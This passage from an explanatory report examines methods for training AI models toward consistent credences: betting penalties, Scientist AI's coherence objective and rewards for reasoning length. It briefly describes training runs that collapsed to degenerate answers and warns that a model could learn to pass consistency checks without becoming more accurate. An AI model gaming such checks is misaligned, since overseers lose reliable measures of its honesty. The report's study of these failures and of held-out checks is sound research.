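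Rewarding accuracy may also improve consistency. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions. The model had fewer violations on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, although the training did not target them.

### Training against a bettor

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) tested a betting penalty on small models and argues that ordinary training on text can create inconsistency. Suppose half the writers in a collection assert a claim and half deny it, but those who assert it wrote 80 percent of the formal passages and those who deny it wrote 80 percent of the casual ones. A model that predicts this text perfectly has a credence of 0.8 in the claim when the question is formal and 0.2 when it is casual. A bettor can ask casually to buy a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true for 20 cents, ask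 formally to sell it back for 80 cents, and keep 60 cents. A larger model would not fix this, because training rewards it for matching the style.

Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on simple facts and added a penalty equal to the profit from two kinds of bets. One exploits differences between the model's answers to a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question about the same claim. The other exploits credences in a claim and its opposite that do not add up to 1. A second experiment also penalized squared error on claims with known answers.

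| Training | Runs | Profit on opposites | Profit across formats | Facts correct | Chains of inference correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only, first experiment | 4 | 0.331 | 0.094 | 86% | 95% |
| Facts and betting penalty | 4 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts only, second experiment | 10 | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts, betting penalty and squared error | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

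A profit of 0.331 on opposites means that the sum of the two credences differed from 1 by about 0.66. The betting penalty almost eliminated this incoherence, but in two of the first four runs, the model achieved this by either moving every credence towards 0.5 regardless of the truth or giving extreme answers that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

The second experiment largely avoided this collapse. Some of the improvement may have come from Dragonevskiy now saving the model at several stages and keeping the best version. A further test, using squared error without the betting penalty, helps separate the two effects. In that test, the profit on opposites fell to 0.118 but the profit across formats did not fall, so the betting penalty was responsible for the agreement between formats.

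The method was less stable on a model with 7 billion parameters. One of four runs got only 51 percent of the facts right, although four later runs with different settings did not fall that low. The effect also appeared in Phi-3.5, a model from another family. These results are encouraging for small models answering questions built from templates, but Dragonevskiy worked alone and did not test ordinary conversation, and the work has had no outside review.

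### The Scientist AI proposal

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build coherence into the main training objective of its system, Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the theoretical case for this. The system's Predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true, and does not choose actions in pursuit of a goal. A second part, the Explainer, proposes hidden facts that could account for the evidence, such as whether a newspaper is careful.

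As Potash describes it, the Predictor can answer a question directly or average over these explanations, as in the example of the textile plant. The training objective penalises conflicts among the probabilities of the explanations. It is lowest only when the Predictor's probabilities match those from exact Bayesian updating, and then the direct and averaged answers agree.

That guarantee applies only to perfect training. Exact Bayesian inference is intractable in general, so a real Predictor would be an approximation, and its direct and averaged answers could still differ. The exact answer also depends on the system's starting probabilities and data. Potash tested ordinary language models rather than a trained Predictor, so those results don't show how well the objective works. They do suggest that a developer who used an ordinary model as the Predictor would face conflicts that more sampling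 does not remove.

### Learning how long to think

Developers can also train a model to control how long it thinks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes higher-reward kinds of attempts more likely. If the reward includes a penalty for each token, the model can learn when to stop without calculating the value of further thought each time, which avoids the regress of metareasoning.

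Suppose a right answer earns 1 and every thousand tokens cost 0.05.

| Tokens | Chance of a right answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 4,000 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

Stopping after about 2,000 tokens works best for problems like these. In 2025, Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck used a related reward to train a small model to match a length given in the prompt. The reward was higher for a right answer and fell with every token above or below the requested length.

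Such rewards are given for one answer at a time, so they don't directly encourage consistency across questions. A model might learn to think for 2,000 tokens about a question that looks hard and 200 about an easier-looking version of the same question, and reach different answers. Like the machine that sorts letters, it could be using the best available program and still be inconsistent.

The evidence on whether more thinking makes models more consistent is mixed. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues in which models that used more reasoning tokens obeyed the expected-utility axioms better, but Potash found no link between reasoning length and coherence. Hägele and colleagues think the small benefit of larger reasoning budgets probably comes from more chances to correct mistakes. None of these studies compared a model before and after training it to control its thinking time, so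 they can't show whether that training makes a model more or less consistent.

### When training makes errors consistent

Critics of consistency training worry that it will make a model wrong in the same way every time. The collapsed runs in Dragonevskiy's first experiment show that this can happen. A forecaster can also pass several of Paleka and colleagues' checks by answering 50 percent to everything.

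Training on a model's own answers has a similar weakness. If the model answers 70 percent of plain questions correctly, training it to ignore added remarks perfectly will leave it at 70 percent, however the user words the question. It will repeat its mistakes even when the user's remark is right. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Africa and Mani showing that consistency training can reinforce harmful traits as well as beneficial ones.

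Training a model to be consistent can also make its errors harder to find. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a consistency check catches 60 of those errors. If training makes the model's answers agree without correcting them, the model will still get 100 wrong, but the check will catch none. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to score well on consistency without forecasting any better. They suggest having an opponent keep looking for new checks that the model is likely to fail. Developers can also reserve some checks for testing.

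Dragonevskiy's results show why such tests are useful. The Phi-3.5 model had almost no incoherence on the negative wording used in training. On a new wording, the guaranteed profit was 0.005, still far below the 0.126 of a model trained without the betting penalty. The improvement therefore extended beyond the training wording, but testing only on that wording would have made the model look more coherent than it was.

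The objection is decisive against training for consistency alone. It is weaker against training that also rewards accuracy, since Dragonevskiy's second experiment improved consistency with little or no loss of accuracy. But rewarding accuracy requires questions with known answers, and consistency checks are most useful when the answers are unknown. The experiments so far give little evidence about whether a model trained on questions with known answers stays truthful on questions without them.

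### Conflicts outside the checks

Every method that compares answers has to choose which answers to compare. Dragonevskiy proves that a bettor who can bet on at most k statements at a time will find every conflict within the groups of that size that it examines, but a bettor limited to pairs would find nothing wrong with the beliefs about the three friends at the bar. A thousand statements form about 500,000 pairs, which a computer can easily check, but they also form about 166 million groups of three and more than 10²³ groups of ten.

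Training on small groups may help with larger ones. In Dragonevskiy's second experiment, the model trained only on pairs, but the profit from bets on three related comparisons (A is larger than B, B than C, and A than C) also fell, from 0.0036 to 0.0015. Conflicts among three comparisons were already rare, so this is only modest evidence that coherence carries over to larger groups.

More checking cannot supply missing information. If every source an agent consults repeats the same false report, the agent can give the same answer however the question is worded and still be wrong. Training also cannot remove the limits that come from self-reference. For example, an agent that knows its own credences exactly has no stable credence in Caie's statement.
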